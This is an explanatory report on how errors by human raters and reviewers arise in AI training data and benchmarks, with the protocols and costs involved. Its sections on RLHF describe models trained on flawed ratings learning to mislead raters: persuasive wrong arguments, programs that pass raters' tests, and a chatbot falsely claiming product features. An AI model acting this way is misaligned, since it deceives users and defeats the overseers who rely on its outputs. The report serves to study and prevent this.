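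Someone has to list the claims first, and people miss many of them. *FactReview* (2026) compared a system that checks claims in research papers with 10 master's and PhD students who had reviewing experience. The students listed and judged the claims in papers from their own research areas. The researchers then pooled the students' claims with the system's and decided which ones belonged on a final list. On average, the students had found 68.3% of the claims on that list, and the system had found 88.1%. Niwa and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model split the answers into claims, and they let raters flag any claim that made no sense.

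Splitting an answer into claims also loses some information. An answer that gives the right dose of a medicine but omits the warning for people with weak kidneys contains no false claim. A simple count of false claims also counts an error in an aside the same as an error in the main point. Niwa and colleagues therefore had raters mark whether each claim directly answered the question, and only a quarter of the claims did.

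Raters usually need to see the whole answer to understand a claim, but the rest of the answer may sway them. Niwa and colleagues found that added context strongly swayed some AI checkers. When they added the question and the full answer to the evidence, the share of claims that one small model labeled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had instructed it to judge the claim alone. They did not test whether reading the full answers also influenced their human raters.

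### Recording the evidence

Niwa and colleagues used one of the most detailed published procedures for checking AI answers. The questions were about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each claim, software searched the web and kept up to ten pages from an approved list of 1,397 domains, mostly run by government bodies, universities, companies and news organizations. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might already contain a verdict on the claim.

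Three professional raters then judged every claim separately. Each labeled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the page, the passage and the time of the judgment. If a claim was wrong, the rater also marked the smallest piece of text that would need to change to correct it. Raters can't easily fake this last step, because they have to decide what the error is before they can mark it. Recording the time matters because the answers to 46% of the questions could change, and a later reviewer might otherwise mistake an outdated label for a careless one.

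The researchers gave priority to evidence when combining the three labels. If one rater found a passage that settled the claim and the other two found nothing, they used that rater's label. A majority vote decided between "supported" and "refuted". These rules settled 98% of the factual labels, and two more raters discussed the remaining claims and chose a label.

Giving priority to evidence makes sense when raters have to search, because a rater who stops early will often report finding nothing. But it also lets one rater who misreads a passage overrule two who correctly saw that it proved nothing. Raters went through the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide, so they may have missed a later page that contradicted an earlier one. They spent about three minutes on each judgment, and the three judgments together cost about $7.50 per claim.

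Two more raters relabeled 50 of the claims to test the finished labels. On factuality, their labels and the original ones all agreed for 47 of the 50 (94%). With so few claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

More importantly, the relabelers saw the passage that the original raters had used. The test therefore shows that several people read the same passage the same way, but not that a new search would have found it. If an original rater had picked an outdated page, the relabelers would probably have confirmed the mistake. A stricter test would give new raters only the claim and the date and let them search for themselves.

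For some true statements, raters have no passage to quote as evidence. If a claim was that an event had not happened, and none of the pages mentioned the event, raters labeled the claim as supported and left the source blank. That is reasonable, but a lazy rater could skip the search and leave an entry that looks just as legitimate, so a supervisor should look at blank entries first.

### Requiring a test run

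A test run is harder to fake than a link, because the project's software can record it automatically. But the rater still decides what to test, and if she tries only the example in the user's request, the program will probably pass, since the model has seen that example too. A project can ask her to include at least one input she expects to break the program, and to write down the result she expects before running it.

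The tests can also be wrong. Some reject correct programs over trivial differences, and others accept programs that solve only part of the problem. A rater who trusts a wrong result will label the program incorrectly. A model can also learn to pass the tests that raters write without solving the problem.

### Judging before seeing AI advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people rely less on wrong AI advice when the design makes them think first. The analysis covers 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

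Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to slow them down: they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that slow people down |
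|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs helped when the AI was wrong, but participants still followed nearly half of its wrong suggestions. People without any AI did much better on the same meals. Overall scores were almost equal, so participants in the slower designs must have done a little worse when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%.

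Buçinca and colleagues analyzed the three designs mainly as a group, and a further comparison found no significant differences among them. The pooled figures can't show how much of the improvement came from committing to an answer first, or whether a short wait would work as well. Choosing ingredients is also much simpler than comparing two long answers.

Accuracy is one reason to have raters of training data record a judgment before they see advice. Another is that the advice can't lead them into the same errors in that first judgment, so a majority vote can still remove many of the errors. The developer can also store the verdicts from before and after the advice and measure how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

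Raters may resent having to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. In this experiment, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a developer shouldn't choose a design by asking raters which they prefer. A rater who wants to save time can enter a random first answer and wait for the AI's. Paying raters for the accuracy of their first answers, measured on items with gold labels, would remove much of the incentive to do this.

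Some projects use the opposite order, with experts reviewing a model's decisions. For *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) needed lists of the key facts in 1,800 conversations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed facts, then reviewed them and rejected some. Four experts reconsidered the 4,759 rejected facts and could see Gemini's reasons for rejecting them. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60, and the project restored only the 1,659 facts that all the experts assigned to them accepted.

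That agreement is hard to interpret because the experts had all read the same argument. If a mistaken reason persuaded both experts on an item, their agreement would look like confirmation. The facts that Gemini accepted both times make up 94% of the final lists, and the experts never reviewed them, so any mistakes that Gemini made twice stayed in.

### Declaring an item beyond one's competence

In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, one of the experts who accepted the false statement about cell division admitted they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A required question such as "Do you know enough to judge this?" would let a rater record that doubt. The project could then send the item to a biologist.

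In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,500 difficult exam questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. They could not establish whether 689 of the questions were sound. They published these separately instead of guessing or deleting them, and included the reason for the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

Pay can easily distort raters' decisions about which items to skip. If skipped items earn nothing, raters will claim to understand items they don't, but if they earn the full rate, raters have a reason to skip whatever looks slow. The number of skipped items doesn't show why raters skipped them. The students in *FactReview* marked 53.6% of their claims as unverified, which could reflect honest caution, a lack of time, or both. A project can learn more by sending a few of the skipped items to other raters with the same background. If those raters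 judge them quickly and correctly, the first rater was probably avoiding work.

### When a second rating helps

A second rating exposes an error only if the second rater gets the item right. In the earlier worked example, each rater was wrong on 30% of items, and their errors were either independent or partly due to a shared misconception. The table shows the results when two of these raters judge each output as right or wrong and a reviewer looks at every disagreement.

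| Measure | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters wrong | 9% | 21% |
| First rater's errors that a disagreement exposes | 70% | 29% |
| Wrong labels among those the raters agree on | 16% | 26% |

Double rating exposes most random errors but less than a third of the errors in the second case. In both cases, many labels the raters agree on are still wrong. A project should therefore also send a random sample of the agreed items to a reviewer, preferably one with different training.

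These figures apply only if neither rater knows what the other decided. Many labeling projects use a cheaper method in which a reviewer reads the first rating and approves or corrects it. The reviewer is then in much the same position as the participants who saw an AI's suggestion first, and she will probably approve some errors she would not have made herself. Having her rate the item before seeing the first rating would take longer but preserve the value of a second opinion.

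### Settling disagreements

Adjudication can go wrong if the adjudicator defers to whoever seems more qualified. *FactReview* guarded against this by hiding whether each claim came from a student or from the software. A project can also hide raters' names and job titles, and show the adjudicator each rater's evidence without the vote count. If the raters settle the matter by discussion instead, they should write down their reasons first, so that a confident speaker can't simply win the others over.

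Some projects use a fixed rule instead of an adjudicator, and the choice of rule determines which errors remain. Suppose three reviewers each overlook 30% of faulty items and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones, independently of each other. If one objection is enough to discard an item, 2.7% of the faulty items get through, but the project throws away 27% of the sound ones. If it takes two objections, 21.6% of the faulty items get through and the project loses 2.8% of the sound ones. The one-objection rule suits a project with plenty of spare items.

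### Hidden test items

A developer can measure individual raters by adding items with gold labels to their ordinary work. If raters can't recognize these items, the results show how they behave when they think nobody is checking. The hidden items should include many wrong outputs, because otherwise a rater who approves everything will look competent.

Judging one rater reliably takes many items. If she accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, her actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If she accepts 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%. A few dozen hidden items are enough to identify very careless raters, but too few to rank the competent ones.

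Hidden items also become less effective over time. Raters who work together may tell each other about them, and raters soon learn to recognize the ones with obvious mistakes. Hidden items also test only for errors that the developer knew how to plant. If everyone on the project, including the author of the gold labels, holds the same misconception, a rater who gets the answer right will be marked wrong.

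### What reviewers missed in SWE-bench Verified

The best evidence on the errors that expert reviewers miss comes from tests of AI models. Researchers sometimes recheck these tests because developers rely heavily on them.

SWE-bench collects real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to fix each problem, and the fix counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of the original tests rejected valid fixes and some problem descriptions left out necessary information. OpenAI hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 of the problems. Each developer first had to pass an entry test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled.

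Three developers reviewed each problem separately and rated the seriousness of any fault from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings and discarded the problem if that rating was 2 or more. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed, partly because three people had checked each one.

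OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, would be flawed.

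Many of the flaws were easy to overlook. In one problem, the automated tests called a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name. A programmer could fix the fault correctly and still fail for choosing a different name. To notice this, a reviewer had to think of a solution unlike the official one. In another problem, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

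By a rough estimate from these numbers, the original reviewers caught at most about 93% of the flawed problems. This assumes that all of the roughly 1,160 problems they discarded were flawed, and that 16% of the roughly 540 they passed were too, which would mean they missed nearly 90. The true share is probably lower, because the strict rule discarded some sound problems, as OpenAI acknowledged, and nobody audited the other 362 in the same way.

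Three reviewers who each independently missed 41% of the flaws would together catch about 93% of them. Even with a catch rate near that level, one problem in six was still flawed after review, because so many were flawed to begin with. The quality of reviewed data depends on how bad the data were before review as well as on the reviewers.

### A second audit of coding problems

OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which combined several of the safeguards discussed above. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Five trained engineers then reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own judgment before looking at the automated analysis, supported it with concrete evidence, and escalated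 cases where they disagreed or felt unsure.

The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set. In a separate review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Both reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither would have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

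The two reviews differed most over tests that checked too little and so accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This kind of fault is the closest match to a rater approving work by mistake. An audit that starts from problems that models fail, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, is unlikely to find many of these faults, because a model that submits an incomplete fix appears to succeed.

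### Exam questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly on academic subjects. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how subject experts wrote the questions and reviewers with graduate training gave feedback on them. The organizers and further experts then approved the final versions. But according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

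The organizers made this worse by rejecting any question that leading models answered correctly. Suppose that 1,000 people each submit a question, 50 of the questions have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before the expert reviewers see any of them.

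In 2025 FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit used independent experts and one of the AI agents FutureHouse builds for searching scientific literature. Phan and colleagues replied with their own expert reviews, and Zhai and colleagues later rechecked the whole set.

| Who checked | Questions | Finding |
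|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted about 29% of answers |
| The test's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18% of answers, or 25% if one objection was enough |
| The test's creators | All subjects | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers |
| Alibaba | All 2,500 | 27% kept unchanged, 46% revised, 28% unresolved |

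Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. When the creators counted a single expert's objection, their figure for biology, chemistry and health moved most of the way towards FutureHouse's. About a fifth of the answers FutureHouse checked could be right or wrong depending on how one read the question, so even a perfect audit would not produce one exact figure.

Alibaba's reviewers kept a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and some of their revisions corrected the wording or notation, so the 73% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. Still, where a question's text or official answer had contained an error, eight AI models scored 30 to 40 points higher after correction, which suggests that many of the corrections fixed real errors. But the reviewers had consulted answers from several models, which may have biased some corrections towards the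 answers models tend to give.

### From test questions to preference ratings

These audits are only indirect evidence about the ratings that train models. The reviewers checked questions, official answers and automated tests, while a rater compares two outputs. A rater can pick the better output without knowing the full answer, and preferring a clearer explanation isn't an error. Approving an exam question with a wrong answer is a different kind of mistake, and it may be more or less common than rating errors.

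The audited items were also unusually difficult, and selecting questions that models fail increases the share of faulty ones. Ratings of ordinary requests, such as those for a recipe or a summary, should contain fewer errors of this kind. However, SWE-bench Verified had three screened reviewers per item, any one of whom could reject it, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had one contractor label most comparisons. Routine ratings on difficult programming or science questions may therefore contain at least as many errors as these tests did.

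McAleese and colleagues came closest to auditing real training data when they had contractors look again at "flawless" ChatGPT answers, but they had no gold labels for determining which reviewers were right. In a more direct study, specialists would recheck a random sample of finished preference labels without seeing the original choices. They would also need to separate factual mistakes from differences of taste.

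## What happens when a model is trained on the ratings

The error rates above are for raters working on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. The model produces more of whatever raters accept, including the errors they miss under their protocol (their time limit, tools and rules). Raters who catch 70% of the errors in today's outputs may catch a much smaller share in the outputs of a model trained on their ratings.

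### How selection raises the false positive rate

Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and raters accept 90% of those. Out of 100 outputs, they accept 45 correct ones. The number of wrong ones they accept depends on their false positive rate, f:

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = 0.5f / (0.5f + 0.45)

| False positive rate | Wrong outputs accepted, out of 100 outputs | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
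|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 15 | 25% |
| 48% | 24 | 35% |

Now suppose the 30% rate is an average over two kinds of wrong output. Two thirds contain obvious errors, and raters accept these 10% of the time. The other third contain subtle errors, and raters accept these 70% of the time. The developer trains the model to produce each kind of output in proportion to how often raters accepted it, then repeats the process with the same raters and protocol.

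| Measure | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50.0% | 75.0% | 82.7% |
| Outputs with obvious errors | 33.3% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Outputs with subtle errors | 16.7% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Outputs that raters accept | 60.0% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| False positive rate | 30.0% | 56.7% | 67.6% |

The raters are still as good at spotting each kind of error as they were at the start, but their false positive rate more than doubles because the errors they could spot have nearly disappeared.

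The model in this example still improves, because raters accept correct outputs more often than either kind of wrong one. If they accepted subtle errors 95% of the time, each round would increase subtle errors relative to correct answers, and eventually nearly every output would be wrong. Raters can favor wrong answers in practice, as the crowd raters in Wu and Aji's experiment did when they preferred a long answer full of errors to a short correct one.

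### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in real raters. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The reading task used Pang and colleagues' two-option questions about long texts. The model chose an option and argued for it, and a rater with access to the text had three minutes to decide which was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own inputs.

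The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 programming raters were university students with Python experience. All of them had passed a trial phase, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The reward used in training came from other sources. For the reading task, the researchers built one reward model from people's judgments of similar arguments and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had no comparable data for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because raters in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

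| Task and reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the rise. The share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the models were hardly more accurate.

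After the model was trained, the error rate rose for 90% of the programming raters and more than 70% of the reading raters, even though they had not become careless. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

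The raters' comments suggest how training changed the model's answers. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted something irrelevant. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selective quotations seemed to fit. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater tried, but after training they could pass every test they were given. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters had to rely more on their tests.

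As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models with gold labels as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the raters' false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment varied neither the raters' time nor their expertise, so it cannot show whether more of either would have prevented the rise. More time might well have helped on the reading task. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read, and Pang and colleagues' raters answered such questions well without a time limit. The programming raters also needed better ideas about what to test, and more time may not have helped them find those.

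### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut the texts so short that, in GPT-4o's judgment, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models weren't given the text at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

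The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why raters found them hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave the whole text to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn correct answers, but the small decline in accuracy in the original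 experiment also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

They tested only one of the three combinations of task and reward, and they did not repeat the human study. Their improved model might still make errors that raters find harder to catch. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, as the example with two kinds of error shows.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people with little time can't check long sources either. This is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since a rater with three minutes for a fifteen-minute text has to judge mostly by the argument. It is a weaker defense of hiding the text from the model being trained, because that model had no honest way to earn a higher reward and training could only make its arguments more persuasive.

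The human measurements remain valid despite this criticism, because the raters could see the texts and still accepted more wrong outputs after training. This shows that training on plausibility alone can make errors much harder for people to detect, but not how large the effect is when the model has the information it needs. The programming result is more robust, since the model received most problems in full and the reward was designed to copy the way raters worked. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

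### Rating advice before and after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained under different rating protocols, which neither of the teams above did. The models were chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement. During training, a language model played the shopper and the rater and simulated the outcomes.

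The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the two chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the product lacked what the shopper needed, 0 means the shopper bought nothing, and 1 means the shopper got the cheapest suitable product. A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

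The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On a separate set of tests for made-up information, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. The training ratings came from a simulated rater, though. The 200 people who tried the chatbots also had no other way to learn about the hidden features before they decided, so the gap between the two chatbots may be smaller where people can check claims themselves.

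*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at what the chatbot had learned from immediate ratings by recording how often it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
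| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used the probabilities the chatbot gave to multiple-choice answers to estimate what factual information it had. Training weakened the link between this information and what the chatbot told shoppers. The chatbot apparently still had the right information but no longer reported it reliably.

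True but misleading statements, such as an adviser praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks, also became more harmful. The researchers estimated that these statements lowered the value of a shopper's decision by 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53. An AI judge identified the misleading statements, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a rater who checks only whether each claim is true would approve all of these statements, and training on her ratings would not remove them.

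### How much label error a reward model tolerates

A simulated shopper who can't see a product's features makes the same mistake repeatedly. Reward models cope much better with random mistakes, up to a point. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this limit in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts and replying in conversations. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels, reversed a chosen share of them and trained a smaller language model on the result. The large reward model then compared the smaller model's outputs with those it produced before this training.

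When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons when 45% of its labels were wrong, but at 50% training made it worse. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd raters' preferences are wrong, so some real datasets may be close to the error rates at which further errors lower the win rate most.

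Simple arithmetic suggests why the loss accelerates. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the right answer leads by 1 − 2e, which is 60 points at an error rate of 20% but only 20 points at 40%. The number of labels needed to detect this lead reliably grows roughly in proportion to:

e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

By this measure, a developer needs about three times as many labels at a 30% error rate as at 20%, and four to five times as many at 40% as at 30%. Lowering the error rate of a poor group of raters can therefore save more labels than lowering a good group's by the same number of percentage points.

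Gao and colleagues also tried discarding the closest comparisons. This helped when errors were concentrated in those comparisons, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help when errors were equally likely in all comparisons. The filter relied on the same large reward model that supplied the gold labels, which a real developer wouldn't have.

Label errors can also damage a reward model while barely changing its accuracy, which is the usual test. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on the data. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs. Halving the larger model's gap took 32.6%. But with 20% reversed, the smaller model picked the preferred output only 2.5 percentage points less often.

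The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. A 90% preference for output A gives a score gap of about 2.2 points. Reversing 20% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 74% and the gap to 1.05 points. A still scores higher, so the reward model is correct on the accuracy test, but a bias towards something else, such as length, can more easily outweigh the smaller gap. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

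Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on the original labels to judge the choices. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the choices improved on a random pick, and at 50% they were no better than random. But every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels reversed, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

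The two studies seem to disagree about which errors matter most. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated in close comparisons did about as much harm as errors spread evenly. In Wu's experiment, reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A likely explanation is that Wu reversed all of the closest comparisons, which would consistently teach the model the opposite preference. Gao and colleagues' simulated raters tended to guess on close comparisons, so many of their mistakes cancelled out.

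Both studies used small models, and Wu did not run the full reinforcement-learning step. An estimated 10% to 15% of the labels in Wu's dataset were wrong before any were reversed, so the total error rates were higher than the shares of reversed labels.

Another of Wu's experiments shows how easily reversed labels can go unnoticed. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the comparisons, the page presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asked for an explanation. The raters noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and in 21% of cases they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected. The page showed only one answer at a time, which made the swaps harder to spot. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that a written explanation confirms the recorded choice.

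These tolerance levels offer little reassurance when raters share a misconception. Suppose 5% of comparisons include an answer with an invented quotation, raters wrongly prefer that answer 90% of the time, and they make no other mistakes. Only 4.5% of labels are wrong, far below the level at which Gao and colleagues saw serious losses. But the reward model can learn to score an answer about 2.2 points higher if it contains an invented quotation, and the language model can then add such a quotation to any answer.

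### When a better protocol removes an error

In the example with obvious and subtle errors, a developer could improve the original protocol either by catching every obvious error or by reducing the share of subtle errors that raters accept from 70% to 50%. Each option leaves the acceptance rate for the other kind of error unchanged.

| Protocol | False positive rate before training | Wrong outputs after two rounds | False positive rate after two rounds |
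|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 17.3% | 67.6% |
| Catches all obvious errors | 23.3% | 16.8% | 70.0% |
| Catches more subtle errors | 23.3% | 10.0% | 47.0% |

The two new protocols look equally good on a fixed set of outputs, but only the second makes much difference to the trained model. Training under the original protocol already removes most obvious errors, so the first adds little by catching the rest. A developer that tests protocols only on ordinary outputs could easily choose the wrong one, so it should also compare them on wrong outputs that raters have previously accepted.

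A protocol is more likely to remove an error permanently if it relies on evidence the model can't influence. Liang and colleagues make this argument for their delayed ratings. A shopper's immediate rating depends on what she expects from a product, and the chatbot's words shape that expectation. Her later rating also depends on how the product performed. Tests the model hasn't seen and sources the rater finds herself have the same advantage.

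A model can learn to pass a check that relies on material it supplies, such as quotations it has chosen. It can also learn to pass a predictable check. If raters always test programs on small, simple inputs, requiring ten tests instead of two will still favor programs that fail only on large inputs. Varying the size and type of input would leave the model less to exploit.

A stricter protocol also works better when the model can give a correct answer. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy rose substantially only when the model and the reward model could both read the text. If a task is beyond the model, the developer can reward it for answering that it can't do the task, because otherwise the most convincing wrong answer will get the highest reward.

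Protecting against one kind of rating error may still lead training to produce more of another. Raters who start checking every claim will catch the shopping chatbot's false statements, but they will still miss misleading selections of true ones, and training may make these more common. None of these experiments compared a model trained on expert ratings with one trained on crowd ratings, or varied how much time raters had, so they can't show how often this happens with expert raters or longer review. A developer can find out by sampling new outputs after each round of training, having specialists supply gold labels for some of them, and measuring the raters' false positive rate again.

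## What each protection costs

A developer can put most of the protections on the same scale by working out what one finished label costs:

cost per label = raters per item × minutes × hourly pay / 60 + tools + rubric writing + review + recruitment

Second ratings increase the number of raters per item, longer review increases the time each rater spends on it, and expertise increases hourly pay. Total pay is the product of these three, so a developer that doubles all of them pays raters eight times as much.

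The remaining terms are each label's share of wider project costs, so they depend heavily on the number of labels. Suppose an expert earning $110 an hour takes an hour to write a rubric for one prompt, and a colleague on the same pay spends half an hour checking it. The rubric costs $165, which adds $82.50 per output if raters use it on two outputs and $1.65 if they use it on a hundred.

Rejected work also raises the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd raters cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some raters' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students were paid more per person but cost less, at $68.75 per 100 in pilot tests, because so little of the crowd's work was usable. The students were also more accurate than crowd raters who described themselves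 as experts in English.

### What raters earn

Published pay rates are hard to compare because some are averages and others are the maximum an advertisement offers. Some of the most detailed figures come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers and has an interest in making the work look attractive. Its *AI Trainer Salary* estimates from job listings that people who train AI earned an average of $31 an hour in early 2026. It puts entry-level work, including general rating of AI answers, at $12 to $25 an hour and expert work at $75 to $200 or more.

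The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed 160 US data workers, who reported median pay of $15 an hour. Only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks.

Even Mercor's own figures for its average hourly rate vary. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found $86 on the company's website. The Swedish news site Dagens PS later found $111 on Mercor's page for experts and reported that Mercor's chief executive put the average at about $125. Mercor's home page lists an "average contracted rate" of $90. An average over contracts can differ from an average over hours worked, which may explain part of the variation.

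Advertised pay for individual specialists is much higher. Recruiters have offered a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour, a physicist up to $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS, which cites Bloomberg.

| Who | Kind of figure | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers in the union's survey | Median they reported | $15 |
| Entry-level AI trainers | Estimate from listings | $12–25 |
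| All AI trainers | Estimated average | $31 |
| Mercor's experts | Averages the company has published | $86–111 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | Advertised range | $60–150 |
| Doctors at Mercor | Advertised range | $110–250 |
| Civil rights attorney | Advertised maximum | $400 |

Advertised pay also varies widely by supplier. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertisements for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents. The median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These may be quite different jobs, but a developer can't tell from the word "expert" which end of the range it is buying.

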